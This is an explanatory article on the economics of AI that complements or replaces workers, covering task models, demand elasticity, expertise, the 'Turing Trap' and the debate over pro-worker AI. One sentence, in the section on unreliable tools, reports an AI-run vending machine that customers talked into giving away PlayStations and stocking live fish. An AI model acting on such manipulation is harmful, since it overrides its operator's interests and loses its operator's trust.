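# Economic incentives for building AI that complements workers instead of replacing them

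## When a machine complements a worker and when it replaces one

The economics of automation is the study of how pay and employment change when machines take on work that people used to do. Artificial intelligence (AI) has widened the subject because AI systems learn from examples, so they can handle writing, programming, medical diagnosis and other work for which nobody can write down a full set of rules. Developers can use the same technology to build a system that reads X-rays in place of a radiologist or one that helps a radiologist with the hard cases. Prices, wages, taxes and regulations affect which product is more profitable. Economists disagree about whether those incentives lean too far towards replacing people and, if so, what governments should do. Much of the debate starts from a shared theory about tasks.

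A task is a unit of work that a firm can assign to a person or a machine, and a job is a set of tasks. Automation moves a task from people to machines or software. Augmentation uses tools to make people more productive at the tasks they keep or to let them do new ones. A technology is a substitute for a given kind of labor if it lowers demand for that labor, and a complement if it raises demand. Automation can complement labor. For example, software that files an accountant's receipts automates a task but may raise demand for accountants.

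### How firms divide tasks between people and machines

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) set out a compact version of the task model in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* Making any good takes a range of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. A worker completes ψ_L(x) units of task x in an hour, and a unit of machinery completes ψ_K(x). The model orders tasks by the ratio ψ_L(x)/ψ_K(x), which measures people's relative advantage. Machines are far ahead at tasks near 0, such as adding up columns of figures, and people's relative advantage is greatest at tasks near 1, such as calming an angry supplier.

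If the hourly wage is w and a unit of machinery rents for R, task x costs a firm w/ψ_L(x) by hand and R/ψ_K(x) by machine. The firm uses the machine whenever it costs no more than the worker, which happens when ψ_L(x)/ψ_K(x) is no greater than w/R. Since ψ_L(x)/ψ_K(x) rises along the line, there is a single threshold task, θ, with machines doing everything below it and people doing everything above it.

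Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and matches 20 invoices an hour to their orders, at $1.50 each, while software does the same for 10 cents. The clerk also settles four disputed invoices an hour, at $7.50 each. Software could settle those for $9 each, including the cost of its mistakes. The firm buys software for the matching and keeps the clerk for the disputes. If the clerk's wage rises to $39, a dispute settled by hand costs $9.75, and the firm saves money by using software for disputes too. The same would happen at the original wage if a better program settled disputes for $7. Taxes also affect this comparison, since a payroll tax raises the cost of the clerk and a tax break on software lowers the cost of the program.

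If the price of the matching software falls from 10 cents to 5, however, no task moves from workers to machines, and the firm pays less for something a machine already did. Cheaper machines displace people only when the lower price moves the threshold, so that machines take over tasks people were doing.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

When the threshold moves up, workers lose tasks, which lowers demand for their labor. This is the displacement effect. The firm's costs also fall, so it can sell more and its customers have more to spend, and both raise demand for the tasks that people still do. This is the productivity effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, add the reinstatement effect, which also counters displacement. Technology creates new tasks in which people have the advantage, and these lengthen the line at the human end.

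| Effect | Wages and employment | Labor share (the part of income paid to workers) |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Down | Down |
| Productivity | Up | Roughly unchanged |
| New tasks | Up | Up |

In the simplest version of the model, firms spend the same amount on every task, so the labor share equals 1 − θ, where θ is the share of tasks done by machines. The average wage equals the labor share times output per worker. If automation raises θ from 0.40 to 0.46, the labor share falls by a tenth, from 60 to 54 percent, and the average wage rises only if output per worker grows by more than 11 percent. If machines do the newly automated tasks 30 percent more cheaply on average, and the stock of machines and the workforce stay the same size, output grows by only about 2 percent and the average wage falls by about 8 percent.

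The effect of automation on wages therefore depends heavily on how much it lowers costs. When a machine is barely cheaper than a person, automating a task saves the firm almost nothing, yet it displaces as much labor as it would if the machine were ten times cheaper. Economists call this so-so automation. It weakens the claim that automation makes up for displacement by raising wages, because the productivity effect can be tiny without the displacement effect being any smaller.

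Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, note that new technology generally raises average wages when the capital stock can grow, but not necessarily when it cannot. If firms can build more machines at a steady cost, machine owners cannot raise their rents, and the gains go to labor, which remains scarce. Labor's share of income still falls, but total income grows by more than enough to make up for it on average, though the average can hide people whose particular skill has lost its value. Whether a fall in demand for some kind of labor leads to lower pay or fewer jobs depends on how readily those workers move elsewhere, and on whether contracts or minimum wages hold pay up.

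The labor share of American nonfarm private businesses fell from 63 percent in 1980 to 56 percent in 2017, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. Using industry-level data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower employment growth of the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth. They infer the displacement and new-task effects from changes in industries' labor shares, so their estimates can include the effects of anything else that changed those shares.

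### Where new tasks come from

No agency records new tasks directly, so economists infer them from new job titles. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) drew on the US Census Bureau's internal index of roughly 30,000 occupational titles, which staff use to classify people's descriptions of their jobs. Staff add unfamiliar titles as they turn up, so comparing successive editions shows when each one entered the index, such as fingernail technician in 2000 and solar photovoltaic electrician in 2018. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) reports this research's estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 held specialties that did not exist in 1940.

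A new job title is only a rough sign of a new task. It often marks a new specialty within an old trade, or a niche that grew large enough for census staff to notice. People painted nails, for example, long before the census listed the job in 2000. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarizes a later paper by the same team, in which 18 percent of US workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. That share is much smaller than the earlier estimate and covers a shorter period. Together, the two estimates support the claim that new work becomes a large share of employment over a lifetime, but they don't show that it arrives fast enough to absorb workers who are displaced suddenly.

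To find out what produces new work, Autor, Chin and their co-authors compared the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of what each occupation produces and what tasks its workers do. A patented method for strengthening fingernails resembles the output of beauty workers, so it counts as augmentation for them. A patent for an automatic mail processing machine resembles the daily tasks of mail handlers, so it counts as automation. New job titles appeared more often in occupations with many augmentation patents, but automation patents had no such effect. Employment and total wages grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation.

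Because inventors may be drawn to occupations that are growing anyway, Autor and colleagues used only the variation in patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, and the pattern held. They also found that automation's negative effect on employment has strengthened since 1980 while augmentation's positive effect has not, though they warn that their measures are too coarse to settle this.

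New work does not necessarily go to the people whose old work has disappeared. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since then, most has been in well-paid professions, and a smaller share in low-paid services. According to the Stone Center's summary, workers who are under 30 or have more education are more likely to do new work. New work pays more than comparable existing work, and this premium is about four times larger when the new work comes from a change in technology. The premium shrinks as more people learn the skill.

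### Why a better tool can mean fewer hours of work

A tool that makes workers more productive may not be good for employment, even if it takes no whole task away from them. Bessen (2019) shows why with a few lines of algebra in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. Let A be output per hour and L the hours of work, so output is A × L. If competition drives the price down to the labor cost of each unit, the price is w/A, where w is the hourly wage. Hours of work then equal the quantity that customers buy at that price, divided by A.

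Whether a machine complements or replaces a worker depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. A 1 percent gain in productivity changes hours worked by (e − 1) percent. If a tool doubles productivity and the price halves as a result, sales grow by a factor of 2^e. Each unit takes half the time, so hours worked change by a factor of 2^(e−1).

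| Elasticity e | Quantity sold | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | 0.71 of the old level |
| 1 | 2 times as much | No change |
| 2 | 4 times as much | 2 times the old level |

The same tool helps each worker just as much in every row. If customers already have nearly all they want, a team of 100 shrinks to about 71. If many people wanted the product but could not afford it, the team grows to 200.

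Bessen fitted demand curves to long runs of American data and found that the elasticity of demand can fall greatly over an industry's life. It fell from about 2.1 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from about 3.5 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from about 6.8 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. He describes these estimates as very rough, but they fit the history. When cloth was expensive, a household bought a first set of clothes. As cloth got cheaper, the household bought more clothes, then curtains, until further price cuts hardly increased sales. In the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption rose a hundredfold, so mills hired more workers. Once the market was saturated, further productivity gains reduced employment. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and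 16,000 in 2011, though imports caused some of the later losses.

The calculation assumes that the firm passes on the full saving to customers. If a firm with little competition passes on only half of it, the price drops by a quarter instead of a half. At an elasticity of 2, sales then rise by 78 percent, and since each unit takes half the time, hours fall by 11 percent. A tool that would otherwise create jobs can therefore cut them when firms have market power.

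The formula also assumes that some human work remains in each unit sold. If a machine does the whole job, extra sales add no hours of human work. Bessen compared the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census with those of 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared largely because of automation. Machines had taken over parts of many other jobs, and in those jobs demand determined what happened to employment. Bessen expected partial automation to remain the norm for ten or twenty years, but people who expect much more capable AI disagree.

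### Which tasks the machine takes

The discussion so far has treated all tasks alike, but it matters a great deal to a worker whether software takes over the tedious part of the job or the part that took years to learn. Autor and Thompson's model builds on that difference with two assumptions. The first is that tasks can be ranked by the expertise they require, and a worker can do any task up to a certain level and none above it. The second is that an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and each worker in it must be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over.

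Their main example compares two office occupations that computers transformed. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled statements. Software took over much of the basic bookkeeping, leaving mostly problem-solving that requires specialized knowledge. Inventory clerks kept stock records and computed prices. Software and handheld scanners took over the skilled work of tracking and pricing, leaving counting, stocking and weighing. Under most theories of automation, both groups should have fared similarly, because computers could do many of the routine tasks in each job.

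| US occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million (−32%) | $13.07 | $18.17 (+39%) |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million (+175%) | $14.30 | $12.43 (−13%) |

Inflation-adjusted pay moved in the opposite direction to employment in both occupations. When software removed the easy tasks, fewer people qualified for the job, and those who did earned more. When it removed the hard tasks, many more people qualified and entered the occupation, which pushed pay down.

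Because two occupations are too few to generalize from, Autor and Thompson repeated the comparison across 303 occupations covering American civilian employment. They scored the expertise in each task by its vocabulary, treating rare words that appear mainly in one field as signs of specialized knowledge. They then matched task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained. Pay rose and employment fell in occupations whose remaining tasks required more expertise than before, and the reverse happened where tasks required less. Separately, occupations that gained tasks grew, and those that lost tasks shrank. A change in the number of tasks affects demand for labor, while a change in expertise affects supply by altering how many people can do the work. *Beyond Job Displacement*, a plain-language version of the research, puts the gain in pay at 18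 percent for each standard deviation of added expertise.

They acknowledge another possible explanation. Their model assumes that demand for every occupation's output is elastic, with e above 1. If companies already had all the bookkeeping they wanted, better software would have cut accounting clerks' jobs through the demand effect that Bessen describes, even if expertise played no role. Saturated demand alone would not raise pay, although average pay could still have risen if employers kept their most skilled clerks and let the others go. The expertise explanation fits the wider data better, since its predictions hold in both directions and across many occupations. But how much each mechanism contributed in any one case, including that of accounting clerks, remains unresolved.

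The effect of automation can also reverse within one occupation. Autor and Thompson point to Amazon's warehouses, where inventory systems first took over the mental tasks and hiring boomed. Amazon is now trying to automate the remaining physical tasks with robots, which may leave far fewer jobs, though those jobs may be more technical and better paid.

### A product's design and its effect on labor

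A developer can design a product as an assistant or as a replacement, but whether it complements or substitutes for a given kind of worker depends on demand, the tasks involved and who else can now do the work. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson illustrate this with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. An "automator" directs untrained people through a repair step by step, with the long-run aim of handing the work to robots. An assistant suggests tests, completes the paperwork and helps certified mechanics with harder faults. A third tool trains mechanics for the new work of maintaining spacecraft.

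The automator devalues the mechanics' training even if airlines hire more people to use it, so employment could rise while pay fell, as happened to inventory clerks. The assistant's effect is harder to judge because it makes every mechanic better but also lets novices take on repairs that airlines once reserved for veterans, whose pay may fall. If airlines need only a limited number of repairs, the assistant may also reduce the number of mechanics. Acemoglu and colleagues regard only technologies that create new tasks, such as the spacecraft tool, as reliably good for workers, though the first spacecraft mechanics will one day face competition from newer ones who work for less.

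Technology designed to automate work can also complement workers. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which automated retyping but not the stories they sold. In 2023 they went on strike, partly over AI that might write the stories. Both technologies automate part of their work, but only AI threatens the expertise studios pay them for.

Whether an AI assistant is worth using depends on the worker. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, argue that the question of how AI affects labor is ill-posed unless it specifies the tasks and workers. In their model, instructing an AI system and checking its output take the worker's time. A lawyer gains from the system only if an hour spent supervising it adds more to the finished case than an hour of unaided work, so a system that drafts quickly may add little for a lawyer who mainly lacks time with clients.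 As the system improves, it first becomes worth using for part of the day, and at a higher level of capability the worker does best to supervise it all day. The product may still be sold as an assistant at that stage, although the worker no longer does any of the original tasks by hand.

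## The case that markets build too many substitutes

Some economists think AI development leans too far towards replacing people. They accept that automation raises productivity, but argue that developers, managers and governments have reasons to replace workers even where a tool that made those workers more capable would create more value. Brynjolfsson made this argument in *The Turing Trap* (2022), months before ChatGPT appeared, and Acemoglu and colleagues developed it further in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (February 2026).

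### The Turing Trap

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person when answering questions. Since then, many AI researchers have tried to match human abilities. Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argues that success would weaken workers' bargaining power.

A firm that depends on what its workers know has to pay them enough to stay, because the knowledge leaves when they do. No one person can know everything it takes to run even a medium-sized business, so many people share this bargaining power. Once software can reproduce the knowledge, a company can own and copy it, and workers lose pay and influence over decisions. Brynjolfsson expects them to lose political influence too, since concentrated wealth tends to bring concentrated political power.

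Governments could tax the owners of the machines and share out the money, but people no longer needed for production would have little leverage if the owners later wanted to change the deal. Brynjolfsson compares this with free trade, where economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners reneged as they gained power. The "trap" is a stable state in which people without power cannot improve their position. The comparison makes the risk credible, but it doesn't prove that redistribution must fail, since people who lose their jobs can still vote.

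Brynjolfsson also argues that imitation creates less value than augmentation. If Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had built machines to do all the work of ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bloodletting, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery. But their health and living standards would have stayed far below ours, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. Similarly, Jeff Bezos could have saved a little money by putting robot cashiers in bookstores, but Amazon instead changed how people find and buy books.

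The Amazon example supports the claim about value better than the claim about workers. Amazon gave customers new abilities, but Brynjolfsson offers no evidence that booksellers gained. The Daedalus story also assumes that machines copy existing work without inventing anything, which may not be true of advanced AI.

Brynjolfsson gives two reasons why firms may not choose augmentation on their own, even if it is worth more. Economists' standard proof that markets are efficient does not hold when innovation changes what an economy can produce, or when a decision harms people who have no part in it. For example, a layoff can hurt the worker's family and town, and the employer bears none of that harm.

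Brynjolfsson also describes why three groups find replacement attractive:

- **Technologists** know that a task is possible and useful if people already do it. That makes copying it a convenient project for a graduate student, whereas inventing a new and achievable task can be as hard as solving it.
- **Managers** can swap a machine into a single task without reorganizing the business, and can easily measure the result. Labor is the largest cost at most companies, and many investors favor businesses that can grow without hiring.
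- **Policymakers** in the United States tax labor more heavily than equipment. They also do too little to support training, which companies neglect partly because a trained worker can leave for a competitor.

These motives are plausible, but the essay doesn't measure how much investment each one diverts. The evidence about how researchers evaluate AI is more direct. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) points out that the main tests of AI systems, from language comprehension to the board game Go, compare them with human performance and reward systems that work alone. According to *UpBench* (2025), a 2025 paper by Haupt and Brynjolfsson addresses this problem by proposing "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together so that researchers can measure how much a system helps.

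### Which technologies count as pro-worker

Brynjolfsson counts anything that extends people's abilities as augmentation. Acemoglu and colleagues use a narrower category because some tools that help people do more can still lower their pay. They define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. According to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Autor asked at the launch event whether a technology makes expertise "more useful, rather than less necessary". The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone knows what pro-worker AI is.

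In this account, expertise is paid well only if someone needs it and few people have it. American school crossing guards typically earn about $40,000 a year and air traffic controllers about $145,000, although both prevent collisions. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days, while a controller needs years of training. A technology that makes a skill common can therefore lower pay, as happened to inventory clerks.

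Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five categories, using electrical work for four of their main examples.

| Category | Example | Value of expertise | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting: workers get better at tasks they already do | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | About the same |
| Capital-augmenting: machines get better at tasks they already do | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | About the same |
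| Automating: machines take over workers' tasks | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down |
| Expertise-leveling: less expert workers take on others' tasks | Pulse oximeter, which reads blood oxygen | Up for newcomers, often down for incumbents | Up or down |
| New task-creating: workers do work that did not exist before | Ethernet, fiber optics, occupancy sensors | Up | Up |

The two kinds of cable stripper let an electrician wire a building faster, but the price of wiring may fall by more than output rises, as in Bessen's account of saturated demand. The robot takes over the task and makes the skill of installing cable nearly worthless in any other job. A pulse oximeter lets a medical technician take a reading that once required one person to draw blood, another to analyze it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. The technician gains, but the others lose out unless they can move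 to harder tasks.

New tasks are better for workers because they raise demand for labor and for skills that few people yet have. Fiber optics and occupancy sensors made buildings' wiring more complex, so electricians had to learn to plan, install and maintain it. Large datasets created the job of data scientist, which US statistical agencies first recognized in 2018. By 2024, 246,000 Americans held the job, at median pay of $113,000.

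But new jobs don't always require scarce skills. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. Some had new titles, but people could learn the work quickly and the pay was low. Acemoglu and colleagues regard these jobs as closer to "more work" than "new work", so their claim that new tasks are "unambiguously" good for workers applies only to tasks that require new expertise.

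The historical record supports the claim that new tasks can offset automation. If automation were the only force at work, labor's share of income would have fallen steadily since the Industrial Revolution. In the United States it rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, and it is generally higher in rich countries than in poor ones that automate less. In Britain, weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century. Wages eventually recovered as railways, offices and new kinds of factories created skilled work. This record does not show that markets supply too few new tasks. For that claim, Acemoglu and colleagues rely on an argument about incentives.

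### Who gains from three tools for mechanics

Their three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics (the automator, the assistant and the spacecraft trainer) show how the categories apply within a single occupation. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics in 2024, and their median pay was $79,000. Mechanics need specialized training and must pass federal exams to become certified.

The automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to direct its user, and would let "any kid with a screwdriver" maintain a plane. Certified mechanics would be worse off, but airlines would save money, passengers might pay less, and pilots would spend less time on the ground. People in lower-paid jobs could also enter the trade.

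Acemoglu and colleagues compare this with ride-hailing apps such as Uber, which removed the need to know a city's streets. The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose sharply between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average. Although the new drivers vastly outnumber the old ones and consumers benefited, they don't classify ride-hailing as pro-worker because their definition is based on the value of expertise. Counting how many workers gained might have led to the opposite conclusion. They acknowledge that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" can differ.

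The assistant also creates practice cases, so novices reach expert level sooner. Because it helps them compete with veterans, it is partly expertise-leveling, even though veterans can use it to solve rare faults they couldn't solve before.

The spacecraft training software benefits trainees, employers and customers, and there are hardly any existing spacecraft mechanics to undercut. This result depends on a growing space industry, which the software's developer cannot provide. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that such cases may be relatively rare.

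### Why an unreliable tool can still be useful

AI systems don't depend on fixed rules, so they can advise on tasks such as planning a lesson or caring for a particular cancer patient, but they are also less predictable than conventional software. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that this often makes AI better suited to collaboration than to automation.

An automation tool acts on its own, so its mistakes take effect immediately. For example, an AI-run vending machine gave away PlayStations and stocked live fish after customers talked it into it. Some argue that such a tool must be almost flawless to be useful. A collaborative tool can help without doing the whole job, as a stethoscope helps a doctor without identifying every illness. It can also be wrong more often, because a person makes the decision and can reject bad advice.

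The argument overstates how reliable an automation tool needs to be. Employers already hire people who make mistakes, and they will accept a machine's mistakes if these cost less than the wages it saves. Comparing AI to a stethoscope is also generous, because AI can recommend the wrong treatment in fluent prose. Its advice helps only if the user can tell when to ignore it. Still, the argument holds for work in which mistakes have serious consequences and an expert can easily spot them. It weakens as AI becomes more reliable, and Acemoglu and colleagues call the core tasks of teachers, nurses and craft workers ill-suited to full automation "at least at present".

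They also describe tools already in use. Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, has an AI assistant that suggests repairs to technicians and reportedly halves the time engineers spend on maintenance reports. There are no data yet on how it affects wages. The evidence is better for a chatbot that a Chinese food-delivery platform gave to drivers with hearing impairments to handle calls with customers. These drivers had been getting worse reviews than their colleagues. The chatbot closed the gap, and they went on to outperform drivers without hearing impairments. This shows that AI can make workers more valuable, though the barrier it removed was unusually specific.

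### How the pursuit of AGI affects research

One definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), from OpenAI's charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the AI field has aimed since it began to build machines that outthink people, and that this ideal influences which projects attract money and talented researchers. The ideal also discourages investment in complements. If AGI will arrive within a few years, companies have little reason to build an assistant for mechanics, and young people have little reason to enter the trade.

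MIT Sloan quotes Acemoglu calling the ambition to build AGI "the enemy of pro-worker AI". A July 2026 essay by Acemoglu, which appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), says that people reason from a few examples and learn from one another, while AI finds patterns in huge amounts of data. Acemoglu concludes that the natural course is to combine these strengths, and predicts that AI will be able to fully replace less than 5 percent of work in the next decade. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Acemoglu said that truly large productivity gains from automation would require something close to AGI.

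Much therefore depends on how soon AGI arrives. If it is distant, companies are neglecting useful tools while they pursue it, but if it is close, pursuing it may be a sound business decision, whatever the effect on workers. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that it is close but say they cannot rule it out, and they recommend preparing for several possible futures.

It is hard to tell from companies' statements how strongly the AGI ideal guides them. *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes a May 2026 post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wanted tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Tadepalli thinks AI companies say such things because they sound better than admitting a plan to automate almost all work.

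Acemoglu also argues that democratic institutions should decide the direction of a technology that could reshape society (reprinted in Gans, 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*). This argument would apply even if the market's choices were efficient.

### Other causes of underinvestment

Acemoglu and colleagues give several other reasons why firms and developers may neglect pro-worker AI:

- Managers may use automation to weaken unions or to cut the premium that workers earn over their next best job, even if output suffers.
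- Leading AI companies have built their businesses around automation software, and start-ups often depend on those companies as platforms or customers.
- Pro-worker tools may take years to develop, while automation products are ready to sell.
- Workers may resist tools that require them to learn new skills or change their habits.

Johnson adds a simpler explanation in an interview with MIT Sloan, calling replacement "the path of least resistance" because it requires little imagination from managers. In an October 2026 IANS report, *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality*, Acemoglu also blames large developers' reliance on corporate software sales and digital advertising.

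Only some of these causes would justify government action. If good tools are merely late, competitors should eventually supply them. If pro-worker tools are less profitable because they don't work as well, the market outcome may be the right one. Acemoglu and colleagues consider both possibilities and doubt that they are the whole explanation. In the version that The Hamilton Project published, they are confident that there is "systematic underinvestment", but in the abstract of their working paper they claim only that market failures "may lead to" it.

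### What supporters of this view concede

Acemoglu and colleagues say that nothing is fundamentally wrong with automation. It lets people with diabetes test their own blood sugar, for example, and small savers invest without hiring a manager. They want a better balance between automation and collaboration, and at the launch event Autor spoke of steering AI "modestly". They note that most real technologies combine several of their five categories.

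They say no authoritative estimates of the current balance exist, and they rely on anecdotes to conclude that much of the investment in AI goes to automation and the pursuit of AGI. At the event, Acemoglu said more bluntly that creating new tasks "is not the direction that AI is going".

Even a well-designed tool may not stay pro-worker once an employer adopts it. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant for cleaners, developed by a start-up and a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. It reads work orders, guides workers through the tasks, explains how to remove stubborn stains, and uses images to check that the job is finished. Amazon, by contrast, uses its Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the underlying technology is much the same, but they see Empowerment Companion as a way to build workers' independence and Flex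 as a way to control them.

They don't know which approach works better, or whether employers will profit more from Empowerment Companion by using it to monitor cleaners more closely. If so, paying developers to build pro-worker software won't be enough, because employers can still use it to control their staff.

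## The case for leaving the direction of AI to firms and users

Several economists and think tanks argue that governments should not try to influence which kinds of AI developers build, whether through subsidies for pro-worker software or by other means. Few of them oppose helping workers, but they would rather do it by paying for training, strengthening safety nets or redistributing the gains afterwards. The most detailed critique came from Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, within weeks of *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* being published. Gans shares some of the paper's goals, including a preference for technologies that make incomes more equal, but thinks its argument fails at almost every step.

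### Scarcity and the value of expertise

Gans finds a paradox in the definition of pro-worker technologies, which are supposed both to expand what workers can do and to make their expertise more valuable. But a tool that gives many people the same capability makes that capability less scarce, which tends to lower its price.

Acemoglu and colleagues warn that a tool that let anyone do anything without training would end the scarcity of skills and turn all labor into a cheap commodity. But the price of a skill also depends on how many employers want it, so capability and pay can rise together when new work appears faster than people learn to do it, as happened with data science. It is therefore consistent to aim for both, but few technologies clearly achieve them.

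Gans then applies the test to education. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well, and universal schooling took away their advantage. Acemoglu and colleagues would class an AI tool with the same effect as "expertise-leveling" and decline to call it unambiguously pro-worker, though nobody has that reservation about schools.

By Acemoglu and colleagues' test, schooling would count as ambiguous, not harmful, which fairly describes its effect on pay, since scribes lost while the newly literate gained. They also distinguish broad skills, such as analytical reasoning, from narrow expertise, such as translation, which a new technology can quickly devalue. Literacy is a broad skill, so teaching it differs from giving novices a tool for one trade. They don't oppose leveling either, and one of their nine policy proposals would loosen licensing rules so that nurse practitioners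 with better tools could do some of doctors' work.

The comparison still weakens "pro-worker" as a guide to policy. A government that supported only tools that are clearly pro-worker would reject those that, like schooling, help most workers at the expense of a few.

### Predicting a tool's effect

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson are helping to develop a classroom tool that would read pupils' quiz answers and suggest how to group the class and what to teach each group. They expect it to make teachers more effective, and think schools might hire more teachers. Gans hopes so too, but points out that the tool might instead be expertise-leveling, letting more people teach well.

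The same doubt applies to tools already in use. US patent examiners have a search tool called More Like This, which finds earlier inventions similar to ones an examiner has marked as relevant. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call it pro-worker if examiners use the time they save for deeper comparisons, but not if they do the same work faster. Tadepalli replies that nobody awarding a research grant could know which will happen. Grant-makers also could not know how demand will respond. Fertilizer, for example, automates none of a farmer's tasks, but farms need fewer workers because people eat little more when food gets cheaper.

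Cash machines (ATMs) are harder still to classify. They took over part of bank tellers' work, but they also led to more bank branches, which helped teller employment. Teller jobs fell later, when the iPhone let customers bank without visiting a branch, although nobody designed the phone to imitate a teller. AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) covers only the effect of ATMs, as evidence that technologies that appear to destroy jobs often create work. The later decline suggests that the difficulty of predicting a technology's effect on jobs is as much a problem for AEI's optimism as it is for steering.

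It may be possible to predict how a type of technology will affect employment even when the effect of an individual tool is uncertain. In the patent study by Autor, Chin and their co-authors, the wording of patents and job descriptions was enough to distinguish, on average, inventions that raised employment from those that reduced it. This gives some support to spreading public money across many projects of a promising type, but it is little help to an official who must judge a single product.

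### What the market misprices

Economists concluded that fossil fuels were a problem because their price left out the cost of pollution. Gans wants advocates of steering AI to show what the price of AI leaves out. Unless they do, Gans sees their proposals as a "laundry list of unobjectionable policies" with no obvious connection to a cause.

That criticism is too harsh, because Acemoglu and colleagues do name distortions, and some of their proposals address them. They want labor and software taxed equally because they think the US tax code favors software, though economists disagree about how much. They want stricter antitrust enforcement because start-ups build what dominant AI firms will buy.

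The complaint closest to one about pollution is that firms train AI on employees' expert work without paying them for helping to build a replacement. But employers already pay wages for that work, and a court or a contract would have to settle whether they owe more.

Other links are weaker. None of the nine proposals directly addresses the worry that firms automate to capture workers' rents (the premium they earn over their next best job). Looser licensing would remove a barrier, but Gans notes that doctors would be unlikely to call it pro-worker. The right size for an intervention is also unclear. To set a pollution tax, a government needs an estimate of the harm per ton, and nobody has a comparable figure for how much pro-worker AI is missing.

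### Automation that opens a job to others

Gans had already challenged the distinction between automation and augmentation. *Do we want less automation?* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) argues that the two are not opposites, because automating some tasks can augment workers elsewhere. *The Turing Transformation* (2023), by the same economists, replies to Brynjolfsson's *Turing Trap*. In its model, a job combines one task that needs a rare skill with another that anyone can do.

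Suppose a repair sells for $100 and takes an hour of ordinary work and an hour of work that requires a rare skill. An expert can do both and earns up to $100 for two hours. Two other workers lack the rare skill and earn $30 an hour elsewhere. If an AI tool does the rare task for $20 a repair, all three can spend their time on the ordinary task. Even if splitting the job wastes a quarter of their effort, each finishes one and a half repairs in two hours, worth $150, or $120 after paying for the tool.

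The expert has lost the skill premium but earns more than before, and the other two earn twice as much. The model holds the price fixed, even though the three now produce four and a half repairs in the time one used to take. The table shows what happens if the extra supply lowers the price.

| Situation | Expert's pay for two hours | Pay of each other worker | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool, price $100 | $100 | $60 | $220 |
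| Tool, price $100 | $120 | $120 | $360 |
| Tool, price $80 | $90 | $90 | $270 |
| Tool, price $65 | $67.50 | $67.50 | $202.50 |

At $80, the expert loses and the others gain, but at $65, the group earns less than it did without the tool. If every worker already has the rare skill, there are no newcomers to benefit. Agrawal and colleagues add that an AI tool can hurt experts even if nobody buys it, because the threat of buying it weakens their position when they negotiate pay.

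Their main example is the taxi trade. London drivers typically studied for three to four years to memorize the city's streets. Navigation software gave that knowledge to anyone with a phone, and Uber and Lyft combined it with digital dispatch. Acemoglu and colleagues count about 289,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States in 2000 and 780,000 in 2018, a rise of 170 percent, although their main text puts the rise at about 60 percent. Drivers' average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average over the period, but drivers together earned as much as 429,000 average workers in 2018, up from 194,000 in 2000.

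These averages mix existing drivers with new ones, so they do not show how much any existing driver lost. How much the new drivers gained depends on what they would have earned elsewhere, though Acemoglu and colleagues take their large numbers as a sign that they preferred driving. Software was not the only cause, since ride-hailing drivers could also work without a taxi medallion, the permit many cities require.

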